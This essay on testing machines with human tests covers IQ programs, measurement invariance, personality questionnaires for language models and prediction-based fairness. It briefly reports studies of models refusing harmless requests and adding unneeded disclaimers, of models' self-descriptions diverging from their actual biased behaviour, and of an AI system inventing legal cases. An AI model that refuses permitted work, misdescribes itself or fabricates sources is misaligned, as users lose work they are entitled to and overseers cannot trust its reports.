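Buckner answers three common criticisms of neural networks in this way. The first is that networks need millions of examples while a child learns from one. Buckner suggests that a fair count for the child is tens of thousands. Human vision takes in roughly 10 to 12 images a second, so a child who plays with a toy for ten minutes gets about 6,000 to 7,200 views of it from many angles, and the brain replays experiences during sleep. The second criticism is that altered images fool networks, but some of the same images also fool people. The third is that nobody can see why a network reached its decision, but psychologists have found that people's explanations of their own behaviour often miss its real causes.

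The point about examples is the weakest of the three. Thousands of nearly identical views of one toy contain far less variety than thousands of photographs of different toys, and Buckner admits that it is hard to decide which features of human learning to count. The general charge is easier to defend. Firestone makes a similar point about Brain-Score, which rates networks by how closely their behaviour and internal activity match those of humans and other primates. A small child would almost certainly score low on behaviour, despite having a human brain.

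### Can any failure be excused?

Adjusting the conditions risks letting a tester who believes in a system explain away every bad result. If the system fails, the tester can blame unclear instructions. If it fails with clear instructions, the tester can say it needed examples, then more time, then a different format, so that no failure would count as evidence that it lacks the ability.

The danger remains under Millière and Rathkopf's definitions. They define competence as the capacity to meet a standard of success under fair testing conditions, and fair conditions as those in which no auxiliary factor interferes with that competence. A tester therefore has to decide what the competence includes before deciding what counts as an obstacle to it. In the letter puzzles, counting positions is an obstacle if the competence being tested is seeing the analogy, but it is part of the competence if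 the test is meant to measure solving such puzzles in any alphabet.

Some critics doubt that the distinction fits language models. People find nested sentences harder as the nesting deepens, and more time or memory helps them. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) finds no reason to think that either would change a current model's behaviour on these sentences. That now looks too strong, because extended reasoning affected how models did on Madhusudan and colleagues' questions. Others, including Dentella, Leivada and colleagues, argue that measuring competence by reading probabilities from a model makes the comparison unfair, because nobody can read them from a person. The choice of measure can affect the verdict. *CogBattery* (2026) gave 54 models text versions of 13 psychological tasks. The models' stated confidence separated right answers from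 wrong ones less well than people's did, but the probabilities inside the models did so about as well as people's stated confidence.

One reply is that an excuse should be accepted only if it explains the failure better than a lack of ability does. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) uses the example of models that miscount the letter "r" in "strawberry". The excuse is that a model receives text in chunks rather than as separate letters. A tester can check this by giving the model the letters one by one, which should improve its count if the excuse is right.

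Unsuitable test conditions do not explain every failure, as Nim's case showed. Kim and colleagues trained nine image-recognition networks on simple drawings, and the networks learned to judge whether one shape touched or enclosed another. They stayed at or near chance when they had to judge whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. Firestone argues that the test conditions do not explain this failure. Poor vision was not the cause, people and networks had the same two possible answers, and even ducklings can manage similar tasks. Firestone therefore accepts that those networks lacked the ability, though networks of other designs may not.

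Testers could also set the conditions in writing before the test. For example, they could specify that each model will get eight examples and each person 40 practice trials, that both may make notes, and that no other help is allowed. A failure then counts as a failure under those conditions. If somebody later thinks of an obstacle that the list missed, the testers should run a new test on new items and let the old result stand. The list should also rule out retraining the system between attempts. Firestone cites networks that classified objects by texture until researchers retrained them on images in which only shape was informative. This shows that such networks can learn to use shape, but not that the original ones already could.

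Evidence from inside a system can help when its behaviour is ambiguous. Millière and Rathkopf want researchers to look for the mechanism that would produce the right answer and for whatever suppresses it, as with the addition networks. Finding relevant information in a model does not show that the model uses it. Millière describes an experiment by Elazar and colleagues, who removed particular grammatical information from a model to see whether its predictions got worse. Removing information that was easy to find did not always make the predictions much worse.

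The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, Lewis's co-author on the letter puzzles, is equally suspicious of successes. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a lecture at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, Mitchell recommends that researchers testing unfamiliar minds watch for their own tendency to see human qualities everywhere, run control experiments against rival explanations, vary the test items, investigate mechanisms, separate performance from competence, and study errors and negative results.

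Mitchell's example of a control experiment is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst found that Hans was reading the questioner's face, and failed when the questioner did not know the answer or stood out of sight. Mitchell's other example from psychology is a 2007 study which found that babies prefer a puppet that helps another puppet up a hill to one that pushes it down. Critics showed in 2012 that the babies might just like the bouncing at the end of the helpful scene. The original team answered in 2015 that the critics' version had made the puppet's goal hard to recognise, so they attributed the critics' result to the test conditions rather than to the babies' abilities. In 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference.

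Mitchell's group found that scores on one test, ConceptARC, can either overstate or understate a model's grasp of the concepts tested. Test takers infer a rule from pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid, and the researchers also asked them to state the rule in words. When the models received the grids as numbers, only about 70 per cent of their correct answers came with the intended rule, compared with about 90 per cent for people, so the models' scores overstated their grasp of the concepts. When the models received the grids as images, they scored badly, but in some cases they gave the right rule and failed because they got the size of the grid wrong.

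## The case that tests built for people measure something else in machines

If the same right answer reflects one ability in a person and something else in a machine, clearer instructions and extra examples cannot make the comparison fair. Sceptics think this is usually the case when a machine takes a human test. One of their oldest pieces of evidence is a third-year student project at Monash University in Australia, in which a short program scored close to the human average on many IQ tests.

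### A small program that took IQ tests

In *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*, Sanghi and Dowe (2003) noticed that IQ tests reuse a few types of question. Their program, about 960 lines long, identified each question's type from keywords. If a question contained words such as "which" and "number", the program treated it as a number series and looked for a stock pattern, such as a constant difference (7, 10, 13, 16) or a constant ratio (3, 6, 12, 24). It could also search a word list to find letters that end one word and begin another, such as the "de" that completes both "wi.." and "..nt".

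Sanghi and Dowe's program could not handle pictures, directions, codes or odd-one-out questions. When it could not take a question with n possible answers, they gave it 1/n of a mark, the average score from guessing.

| Test | The program's IQ |
|---|---|
| A.C.E. | 108 |
| Eysenck, tests 1 to 8 | 107.5, 107.5, 101, 103.25, 107.5, 95, 112.5, 110 |
| Testedich.de | 84 |
| A Norwegian online test | 60 |
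| I.Q. Test Labs | 59 |

The program averaged 96 over the twelve tests, but the psychologist Hans Eysenck wrote eight of them, and its average on the other four was about 78. It did well on mathematical and logical questions and badly on those that required general knowledge or an understanding of language. A person's results on different IQ tests usually agree fairly well, so the spread of more than 50 points in the program's scores suggests that its IQ does not mean the same thing as a person's.

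People also did some of the program's work. Sanghi and Dowe had spotted the patterns behind the questions, and they retyped most of the questions in a form the program could read ("wi..nt" became "2-wi-nt"). A small change of wording could make the program fail. Hernández-Orallo (2016) remarks in *AI Evaluation* that when a system contains a lot of built-in knowledge, testing it partly evaluates the researchers who designed it.

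In 2011 Douglas Detterman, the editor of the journal *Intelligence*, proposed IQ tests as the right measure for machines. IBM's Watson had just won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, and Detterman offered to have experts put together a set of intelligence tests to measure its IQ. The challenge had two levels. Programmers could know the types of test in advance only at the easier level, and Detterman would call a machine truly intelligent only if it passed the harder one.

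In *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012) agreed that IQ tests were a better measure than chess or quiz shows. They conceded that Detterman's experts could easily assemble tests that the Monash program would fail. But programmers would then extend the program, and the experts would have to find new questions, just as websites have to update CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that people could read and software at the time could not. The remaining questions would be those that separate people from the latest machines, which might not be the ones that measure intelligence best.

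This reply is weaker against Detterman's harder level. The program's scores of 59 and 60 suggest that a varied set of unfamiliar tests would have revealed its limitations. Its success therefore shows how easily a narrow test can mislead, but does not settle whether a broad one would.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo make another argument, which does not depend on the program being crude. Test makers choose questions on which people differ, and leave out abilities that nearly everybody has. A high score is informative about a person partly because the tester can assume the person has those common abilities, which is not a safe assumption about a machine. *Position* gives an example from law. Researchers reported that GPT-4 had passed the American bar exam, and a judge in Wyoming later sanctioned three lawyers for citing fake cases that an AI system had generated. Bar examiners have little reason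 to check whether candidates invent cases, because very few human candidates would, so the exam can miss this weakness in an AI system. One incident does not show how often AI systems invent cases.

### What an IQ means for a machine

Test makers usually calculate an IQ as

IQ = 100 + 15 × (score − average) / standard deviation

where the average and the standard deviation come from a sample of people. Suppose adults get 30 questions right out of 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 6. Somebody who gets 42 right is two standard deviations above the average and has an IQ of 130, higher than about 98 per cent of adults.

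If a machine gets 42 right, it has also done better than about 98 per cent of adults on these questions. But the evidence that IQ scores predict schoolwork comes from people, so the machine's score of 130 is no basis for predicting how it will do at anything else.

Comparing machines with other machines instead would require an average machine, an idea Dowe and Hernández-Orallo call "ridiculous". Testers usually judge a question's difficulty by how many people fail it, but a programmer can write a machine that fails the easy questions and solves the hard ones. Legg and Hutter add that some machines could outperform others by many orders of magnitude, and that norms for machines would keep going out of date as the technology improved. The human scale also has a maximum. In the example, a perfect score gives an IQ of 150, so two machines that answer everything correctly get the same IQ even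 if one is far more able.

### Measurement invariance

Psychologists had to deal with a similar problem long before anybody tested machines, because a test that works in one group of people may work differently in another. They describe the relation between a score and an ability with a simple model:

score = intercept + loading × ability + error

The intercept is the expected score of someone at the zero point of the ability scale. The loading is the number of points each extra unit of ability adds. The error covers everything else that affects the score, such as lucky guesses and a bad night's sleep. Measurement invariance means that equally able test takers have the same chances of each score, whatever their group. Here it requires the intercept, loading and spread of errors to be the same in both groups.

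Suppose the intercept is 20 and the loading is 10 for people, while the intercept is 50 and the loading is 4 for a certain kind of machine. The machines' intercept might be higher because of contamination, for instance, if their training data included some of the questions. The errors average out to zero.

| Ability | Expected score of a person | Expected score of a machine |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | 62 |
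| 5 | 70 | 70 |
| 7 | 90 | 78 |

At an ability of 3, the machine scores 12 points more than an equally able person, and at an ability of 7 it scores 12 points less. A tester therefore cannot correct for the difference by subtracting a fixed number from every machine's score. A person with an ability of 5.8 and a machine with an ability of 7 also get the same score, 78 points.

Nobody can observe ability directly, so testers estimate the intercepts and loadings from the way answers to different questions vary together, usually with confirmatory factor analysis. They then check whether the estimates for the two groups differ by more than chance would explain. *Position* also mentions a weaker requirement, metric invariance, under which only the loadings have to match. If the loadings match but the intercepts differ, one unit of ability adds the same number of points in both groups, but a person's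 score and a machine's score are not directly comparable.

The best-known human precedent is the Flynn effect, the rise in IQ scores from one generation to the next. In many countries scores rose by about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century. If the tests were measurement invariant, meaning that they measured the same abilities in the same way in each generation, the rise would show that those abilities had increased. Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues compared generations on five intelligence tests in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?* (2004) and found that invariance did not hold. Greater ability may therefore explain some of the rise, but it cannot explain all of it.

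Armstrong and Woodley (2014) use this finding to argue that the general factor, the statistical dimension shared by scores on different mental tests, has not risen. They also cite an analysis of more than 17,000 people in which the gains tended to be larger on subtests less closely tied to that factor (a correlation of −0.38).

People born a few decades apart have the same kind of brain and much the same culture. If a test can measure different things in them, nobody should assume that it measures the same thing in a person and a language model. This is a reason to check, but it doesn't settle the result. A test that gives misleading comparisons between two groups can still be useful within each one. For example, it may rank people of the same generation well.

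### What happened when language models took questionnaires

Researchers have mostly checked this on questionnaires about personality and attitudes. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) gave three models a standard 50-item personality questionnaire and compared their answers with those of about a million people online. Many of the items come in opposites, such as "I am extraverted" and "I am introverted", so a respondent who agrees with one should disagree with the other.

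Sühr and colleagues measured how far respondents broke this rule on a five-point answer scale. They reversed the scores of the opposite items, so that a high score always meant more of the trait, and then subtracted the average for the reversed items from the average for the ordinary ones. Someone who answers 4 ("agree") to both statements about extraversion gets 4 on the first and 6 − 4 = 2 on the second, a difference of 2. The difference averaged close to 0 for people and was 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. GPT-4's result was higher than that of 89 per cent of people, unusual but not statistically significant. All three models are long out of date.

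This tendency to agree is easy to miss in the final scores. If half the items are reversed, a program that always answers "agree strongly" averages 3, the middle of the scale. *Position* notes that human averages on one such questionnaire lie between 2.89 and 3.66, so a model can get a normal-looking personality score by giving every item the same answer.

Sühr and colleagues also examined whether models' answers vary together as people's do. People's answers to this kind of questionnaire fall into five clusters, the "Big Five" traits such as extraversion and conscientiousness. The researchers had each model complete a second questionnaire 100 times in each of several set-ups, some of which had the model play different characters. No model reproduced the five clusters in any set-up.

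*Position* examines one item of that questionnaire, "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things". The item's loading on open-mindedness is 0.60 in people and was 0.25 in GPT-4. A loading works like a correlation, so its square gives the share of the variation in answers that open-mindedness accounts for, which is 36 per cent in people and about 6 per cent in GPT-4. However, GPT-4's 100 sets of answers came from the same model, as if one person had taken the questionnaire 100 times. One person's answers may vary from day to day in a different pattern from answers across many people, so the two loadings are not strictly comparable. *Position* acknowledges that treating a model as a population is open to dispute.

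A more direct check is to see whether a model's scores match what it does. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, treated each of 17 models as one individual and gave it established tests of sexism, racism and moral values. They paired each test with a practical task:

- For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for men and women, and the researchers counted gender-stereotyped words.
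- For racism, the models recommended neighbourhoods to otherwise identical white and Black users who were moving house, and the researchers compared how well-off the neighbourhoods were.
- For moral values, the models gave advice on everyday dilemmas.

In Jung and colleagues' study, models that scored higher for sexism also tended to score higher for racism, as people do, with a correlation of 0.47. But the test scores had only weak positive or even negative correlations with behaviour in the tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score but used many words like "warm" in its letters for women. Larger models tended to get lower racism scores than smaller ones from the same family, but their housing recommendations were more biased.

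Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt statement such as "Women are too easily offended" triggers a model's safety training but a request for a reference letter does not. Their evidence is limited because they used one task for each trait and only 16 or 17 models, too few to estimate a correlation precisely. Even a correlation of 0.47 falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance if each model counts once. Some models also answered inconsistently. When the researchers reversed the order of the answer options, one small model kept only 19 per cent of its answers on the sexism test.

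The questionnaires may not have failed just because they were designed for people. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested that explanation with a questionnaire about things that language models do, such as refusing harmless requests and adding disclaimers. The 25 models gave consistent answers over 30 repetitions, and the answers fell into five stable clusters. Contreras then had 151 people rate samples of the models' actual responses.

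The models' descriptions of themselves still hardly matched the ratings. The correlation averaged 0.09 (95 per cent interval −0.07 to 0.18). It was highest for verbosity, at 0.40, and was −0.14 for caution, although human raters and AI judges largely agreed on which models were cautious. A questionnaire designed for language models thus had much the same problem as the human ones, so the trouble seems to lie at least partly in asking a model about itself. A failed human questionnaire is therefore weaker evidence against human tests in general than it first appears.

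### How far this carries over to ability tests

A reasoning test scores answers as right or wrong, so it does not depend on self-description. A model can produce a description of itself as fair-minded whether or not it behaves that way, but it can complete a hard number series only by producing the right answer. The mismatch that Jung and colleagues and Contreras found between models' statements and their behavior therefore does not transfer directly to tests of ability.

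The requirement of invariance does apply to machines, because a right answer can still be reached in different ways. Sanghi and Dowe's program is an extreme example. A more recent example comes from the ConceptARC grids, where models gave the intended rule for a smaller share of their correct answers than people did. *Position* makes a similar point about MMLU, a popular multiple-choice benchmark with 1,763 questions on law and only 303 on chemistry. Extra training on law can raise a model's overall score considerably, but few people would say it made the model more intelligent in general.

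To check whether a test measures something different in machines, researchers can compare people and models with the same total score. If the people tend to get some questions right and the models tend to get others right, those questions work differently for the two groups. But a proper analysis needs a representative sample of models, and it is unclear what that would be. One public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but many are variants of the same few, so it has far fewer than 4,500 independent test takers.

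*Position* opens by comparing human tests used on AI systems to a heart-rate monitor attached to a robot arm, which may display a number even though the robot has no pulse. The comparison is apt for personality, since it is doubtful that a model has the trait at all, but it goes too far for reasoning, because current models do solve problems, including some that no person had solved. It remains uncertain whether a given score represents the same amount of ability in a model as in a person. The paper accepts that benchmarks can rank models reliably across related tasks if the models had the same training data, but people and models never have the same training data. It recommends that researchers stop using human tests on AI systems and develop tests specifically for those systems.

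Giving people and machines different tests would solve this problem, but it would leave no common scale for comparing the two.

### Tests for any agent

Some researchers have therefore tried to design tests that don't favour any kind of test taker. In an early attempt, the C-test of 1998, test takers completed series much like those in IQ tests, but the complexity of each series was calculated mathematically instead of by counting how many people failed it. In a small trial, people's results correlated strongly with their IQ scores. But according to Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, Sanghi and Dowe's program also did slightly better than people on the C-test, so defining complexity precisely had not kept a narrow program from scoring well.

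Legg and Hutter replaced the fixed questions with environments in which an agent has to learn by acting. An agent is anything that receives information and chooses actions, so it can be a person, an animal or a program. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins in each round and rewards the agent for correctly guessing the number of heads. Always guessing one head wins half the rounds if the coins are fair, and an agent that notices a bias can do better. The agent needs no instructions because it can learn what to do from the rewards, as animals do in training, but a low score may mean that it never worked out what the task was.

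Their measure of an agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where π is the agent, μ is an environment, and the sum runs over every environment that a computer can describe and whose total reward is at most 1. V is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1. K is the complexity of the environment, defined as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

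In a test with just two environments, one with a complexity of 3 bits and the other 20 bits, the first has a weight of 1/8 and the second about one in a million. A specialist that gets no reward in the simple environment and the full reward in the complex one scores about 0.000001. A modest learner that gets 0.6 in the simple environment and nothing in the complex one scores 0.075. This is why Legg and Hutter rate Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, below a very basic program that only remembers which actions have brought rewards.

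The weighting rewards finding simple patterns, which Legg and Hutter regard as central to intelligence, but it also lets simple environments dominate the total. An environment's complexity also depends on the programming language used to describe it. Legg and Hutter expect the differences between reasonable languages to be small, but even a ten-bit difference changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a thousand.

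Nobody can calculate the measure exactly, since no program can find the shortest description of everything and there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter present it as a definition of intelligence and leave building a practical test to later work. They also wonder whether people would score much higher than some learning programs, since much of the human brain deals with information from the senses. Only an experiment could show whether they would.

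### The 2011 experiment

Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, ran such an experiment with a simplified test in this tradition. The player moved between cells, three in the smallest exercise and nine in the largest. Two characters, Good and Evil, moved through the same cells in a repeating pattern. Good left positive rewards and Evil left negative ones, but players did not know at the start which was which. Each reward was between −1 and 1, and a player who moved at random could expect an average of 0.

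Twenty students and staff from a university department took the test, as did Q-learning, a simple program that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings in each situation. Each person and the program made 350 moves across seven exercises. The tasks were the same, but people saw coloured squares, with neutral symbols for the characters so that their appearance didn't reveal which one was Evil, while the program received the contents of the cells as data.

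The program averaged 0.259 and the people 0.237. The difference is not statistically significant, and with so few participants, the published figures are compatible with anything from a lead of about 0.05 for the people to a lead of about 0.09 for the program. The researchers had tuned the program beforehand by trying 400 combinations of settings on random environments, an advantage the people did not have.

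Insa-Cabrera and colleagues did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they inferred that their test had missed the real difference between the program and people. They suspected their method of generating environments, which made simple patterns the most likely and left no room for building on earlier knowledge or interacting with others. Legg and Hutter's measure also gives more weight to simple environments, so it may have the same weakness.

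It is reasonable here to blame the test when a simple program does as well as people, just as anyone would reject a thermometer that gave the same reading for ice and boiling water. It was known before the experiment that Q-learning, in the form that took the test, could not hold a conversation or plan a journey. But this argument relies on knowledge from outside the test. One could object that it protects the belief that people are more intelligent, because if a test counts as faulty whenever a simple program matches people, no result could ever show that the program is their equal. The argument would also be much harder to make about a current AI system, which does some things better than any person and others worse.

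In *On the universality of cognitive tests*, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013) thought that the 2011 prototype might well be universal, in the sense that any kind of agent could take it, but that it did not measure intelligence properly. They require a universal test to give everyone exactly the same task and to adapt its presentation to each test taker without adding or hiding information about the task. The 2011 test nearly met that standard, yet it failed to separate people from a program that could do almost nothing else. To find out whether a better version measures intelligence, researchers would have to compare its scores with how the same people and programs perform on other tasks.

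## The case for judging a test by how well it predicts

An employer who tests applicants, or a hospital that tests an AI system before letting it draft letters to patients, wants to know how well the applicant or system will do the work. People who judge a test only by its predictions consider it good if its scores forecast later performance, and fair if it has equal prediction, meaning that the same score forecasts the same outcome for every kind of test taker.

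One considerable advantage of this standard is that people can apply it without agreeing on what intelligence is. Chen reviews six definitions, ranging from IQ scores to learning efficiency, and complains that none has wide support. Makers of IQ tests have managed without an agreed definition. According to Richardson and Norgate, they typically try out many questions and keep those on which people's results agree with a criterion such as school marks. Another advantage is that a prediction can be shown to be wrong. The employer can write down a forecast for each new worker and compare it with the worker's performance a year later, whereas a dispute about whether a language model "really" reasons can go on indefinitely.

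The standard would also settle some arguments about test conditions. If testers disagree about whether a model should have its own company's harness, or whether a bookkeeper should have a calculator, they can try both options and adopt the conditions under which scores best predict performance at work.

### Cleary's definition of bias

In *Test Bias*, a report for the Educational Testing Service, Cleary (1966) used prediction to judge whether a test is fair. By this definition, a test is biased for members of a group if the predictions made from their scores are consistently too high or too low. The definition became well known after a journal published it in 1968.

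To apply the definition, a researcher finds each group's regression line, the straight line that best predicts the outcome from the score. If two groups have the same line, the same score predicts the same outcome in both. If one group's line is lower, a prediction that ignores group membership will be too high for that group, and the test is biased in its favour.

Cleary compared Black and White students at three racially integrated colleges, using the Scholastic Aptitude Test (SAT), an American university entrance exam. At two colleges in the east, the lines for the two groups did not differ significantly. At the third, in the southwest, the test overpredicted how well Black students would do, so by Cleary's definition it was slightly biased in their favour. The 1999 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* still described Cleary's definition as broadly accepted,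 as Borsboom (2006) points out in *The Attack of the Psychometricians*.

In theory, Cleary's standard extends easily to comparisons between people and machines. Suppose bookkeepers who score 80 on a test later enter 95 per cent of invoices correctly, on average. The test meets the standard only if AI systems that score 80 also average 95 per cent. If they average 85 per cent, the test is biased in favour of the AI systems, even if everybody took it under identical conditions. An employer who knew this could use scores to predict accuracy separately for each group. But finding the line that relates AI systems' scores to their accuracy requires many systems with different scores and a record of each one's work, because a single system provides only one point.

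### Equal measurement, unequal predictions

The psychometrician Roger Millsap showed in 1997 that when two groups differ in average ability, a test that measures both in the same way will generally predict differently for each. He returned to the subject in 2007. In Borsboom's summary, if the same score forecasts the same outcome in two such groups, the test must measure them differently.

A simple case shows how this happens. Let

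score = ability + error

outcome = ability + other causes

in both groups. The errors and the other causes average zero, and they are unrelated to ability and to each other. Because equally able people have the same chances of each score, whatever their group, the test has measurement invariance.

Ability follows a bell curve in each group, with an average of 100 in the first group and 120 in the second, and a variance of 180 in both. "Ability" here means only how good people are now at what the test measures, whatever the cause. The errors follow a bell curve with a variance of 45, so the scores in each group have a variance of 225. The reliability, the share of that variance due to ability, is 180/225 = 0.8.

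The best forecast of a person's ability comes from a formula that the psychologist Truman Kelley published in 1927:

forecast = group average + reliability × (score − group average)

Since the other causes average zero, this is also the best forecast of the outcome. For somebody who scores 110, it gives

first group: 100 + 0.8 × (110 − 100) = 108

second group: 120 + 0.8 × (110 − 120) = 112

The forecasts differ because a score of 110 more often reflects good luck in the first group and bad luck in the second. A person with an ability of 100 scores 110 with ten points of good luck, and a person with an ability of 120 scores 110 with ten points of bad luck. Good and bad luck are equally common, but the first group has about three times as many people with an ability of 100 as with an ability of 120, so the lucky ones outnumber the unlucky ones by three to one. In the second group the proportions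 are reversed. The same pattern holds for smaller and larger amounts of luck, so the average ability of people who score 110 is a little below 110 in the first group and a little above it in the second.

The gap between the forecasts is (1 − reliability) × the difference between the group averages, here 0.2 × 20 = 4 points. It disappears if the test has no error or the groups have the same average. It could also disappear by coincidence, for example if the other causes added four points to every outcome in the first group.

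By Cleary's definition this test is biased in favour of the first group. A tester could remove the bias by taking five points off everyone's score in that group. A member of the first group who scores 110 after the deduction would have scored 115 before it, and the forecast for 115 was 112, the same as the forecast for 110 in the second group. The two lines then coincide at every score. But a member of the first group can expect to score five points less than an equally able member of the second. Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts (2008), in *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance*, cite Millsap for a less obvious way to remove bias by Cleary's definition, which is to add questions that are biased against the lower-scoring group. They think this is a good reason not to define bias by prediction.

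Even before anyone takes points off, the original test can also fail Chen's reflection principle, which requires that whoever does better on the test is likely to do better in the real world. Suppose a member of the first group scores 112 and a member of the second scores 109. Their forecasts are 109.6 and 111.2, so the person with the lower score will probably do better. The member of the first group must lead by more than five points for the ranking to be more likely right than wrong, even though the test measures both people in exactly the same way.

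Cleary's verdict can reverse if a researcher compares the test scores of people who had the same outcome. Suppose the other causes also have a variance of 45. Among people whose outcome was 110, those from the first group had scored 108 on the test on average, and those from the second group 112. People from the first group did equally well with lower scores, so the test now appears to be biased against them. Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts use this reversal as another argument for defining bias by the relation between ability and score.

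In 2000 the psychologists Hunter and Schmidt declared the issue of test bias "scientifically dead" because researchers hardly ever found unequal predictions. Borsboom argues that this finding was instead a reason to investigate, since equal predictions for groups that differ in average ability are a sign that the test measures them differently.

Very few studies have checked both kinds of fairness on the same data. *High-Stakes Testing Case Study* (Culpepper, Aguinis and colleagues, 2019) did so with SAT scores, school grades and first-year marks from 176 colleges. The mathematics part of the SAT failed the check for measurement invariance in 74.5 per cent of comparisons between Black and White students and 29.9 per cent of those between Hispanic and White students. Black students scored nearly a third of a standard deviation lower in mathematics than White students of the same ability, where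 "ability" is whatever the parts of the SAT and school grades have in common. That estimate depends on the assumption that at least one of these measures works identically in both groups.

The predictions differed too, but when Culpepper and colleagues allowed for error in the scores, nearly a quarter of the statistically significant gaps between the lines were no longer significant. One would expect this if part of the gap arises as in the worked example. But corrected estimates are usually less precise, so some of the gaps may only have become harder to detect.

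### One pass mark or two

Separate forecasts are more accurate, but using them to choose between people means setting separate pass marks. To hire only people with a forecast of at least 112, the employer in the example would have to require a score of 115 from the first group and 110 from the second. Many people would call that discrimination. The statistician Howard Wainer, whom Borsboom and colleagues quote, distinguishes tests used as measurements from tests used as contests. A doctor making a diagnosis should use everything known about the patient, including group membership. In a contest for a job, Wainer thinks it improper to prefer one of two people with the same score because of that person's group.

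Borsboom and colleagues tend to agree, but they show that a single pass mark can reject a larger share of suitable people from the lower-scoring group. In one of their examples, a test wrongly rejects 16 per cent of applicants who are only just good enough and 2 per cent of those who are comfortably good enough, whatever their group. If 80 per cent of suitable applicants in the lower-scoring group are only just good enough, compared with 20 per cent in the other group, the test rejects about 13 per cent of suitable people in the lower-scoring group and 5 per cent in the other. In simulations where the group averages were one standard deviation apart, the share of suitable people whom the test accepted differed between the groups by 5 to 10 percentage points.

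Wainer's objection has much less force when the choice is between a person and a piece of software. An employer who finds that a score of 80 means different things for bookkeepers and AI systems has little reason to treat the scores as equivalent. But anyone claiming that a machine is as able as a person needs a test that measures ability the same way in both, and a test can predict both accurately without doing that.

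### Does it matter what the test measures?

Borsboom's more basic objection applies even when the predictions are equal. In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A correlation between the scores and a later outcome establishes neither condition. For example, taller people tend to be heavier, so a shop could use customers' weight to predict their trouser length better than by guessing, even though a bathroom scale does not measure height.

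The shop can reply that it only wants the trousers to fit. If its forecasts are good enough, knowing what the scale measures does not help with the next sale. Employers can say the same of a hiring test. They can also say that Borsboom's condition is hard to meet without an agreed theory of cognitive ability. Employers who waited for such a theory would have to choose staff by other means, which might predict job performance less accurately.

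This is a good reply as long as the customers stay the same. Suppose many of them take up weightlifting and gain ten kilograms. The shop starts sending them longer trousers, although they are no taller. The scale is still accurate, but the relation between weight and height has changed. If the shop had known that its scale measured weight, it could have foreseen the problem instead of learning about it from returned parcels. People who use a test can therefore do without an explanation as long as they test the same kind of applicant for the same job and keep checking the results. They need one to judge whether the forecasts will still hold after something changes.

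Anyone who judges a test by how well it predicts must choose which outcome to forecast and when to measure it. Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts regard both choices as partly arbitrary, and they can determine how well the test appears to predict. Richardson and Norgate cite a study of salespeople in which scores for general cognitive ability correlated moderately with supervisors' ratings (0.40) but hardly at all with actual sales (0.04). A claim that a test "predicts performance" is therefore incomplete without a named outcome.

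### Why a forecast may not carry over to machines

A test predicts how well people will work partly because the qualities it measures tend to come with others it doesn't. Suppose success in a job is the average of two qualities, reasoning and follow-through (for example, remembering last week's instructions and noticing that a file is missing). Both are measured in human standard deviations from the human average, and the test measures only reasoning, without error. Suppose also that people who are 1 above average in reasoning are typically 0.6 above average in follow-through. Their expected success is then (1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.8.

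A kind of AI system might also be 1 above the human average in reasoning but typically 2 below it in follow-through. Its expected success would be (1 − 2)/2 = −0.5, well below the average person's. The person and the machine have the same score and the same reasoning ability, which the test has measured perfectly. A more reliable test would have narrowed the gap between the forecasts in Millsap's case, but it would not narrow it here. The tester has to measure follow-through as well or collect results from AI systems at work.

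Chen gives two reasons to expect such differences. First, an AI system is much easier to specialise than a person, as the Monash program illustrates. Second, contamination can raise a system's IQ score above that of a system that is better at other things. Contamination is also why Chen does not accept the rising IQ scores of newer models as proof that the tests track progress in AI.

Kelley's formula also requires a group average, and an AI system has no obvious group. A tester could use the average of all public models, of one company's models or of earlier versions of the same model, and each choice would give a different forecast. Repeated testing makes the choice matter much less. If a system takes ten equivalent versions of the test in the example and the errors are independent, the error variance of its average score falls from 45 to 4.5 and the reliability rises to about 0.98. An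 average score of 110 then gives a forecast of 109.8 with a group average of 100 and 110.2 with a group average of 120. But averaging reduces only errors that change from one sitting to the next, so it would not help if contamination raised the score on all ten versions.

The most direct remedy is to measure how well AI systems with known test scores do the job. For some jobs this is quicker than with people. An employer can give a system a thousand old invoices whose correct entries are on file and have the result the same day, instead of watching a new bookkeeper for a year. This is much harder when the quality of the work shows only after many months, because by then the developer may have replaced the model.

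## Do IQ scores predict job performance?

Psychologists have compared people's scores on mental tests with their performance at work since the 1920s. These studies avoid the problems of testing machines because they only test humans, but their published estimates of the correlation still differ by a factor of more than two.

According to Richardson and Norgate, hundreds of studies from before the 1970s found correlations of about 0.2 to 0.3, which varied widely between workplaces. The psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter suspected that small samples and poor measurements were hiding a stronger relation. They developed ways to correct for these flaws and pool the studies' results in a meta-analysis. In 1998 they put the correlation at 0.51, in a paper that had more than 6,500 citations by early 2023.

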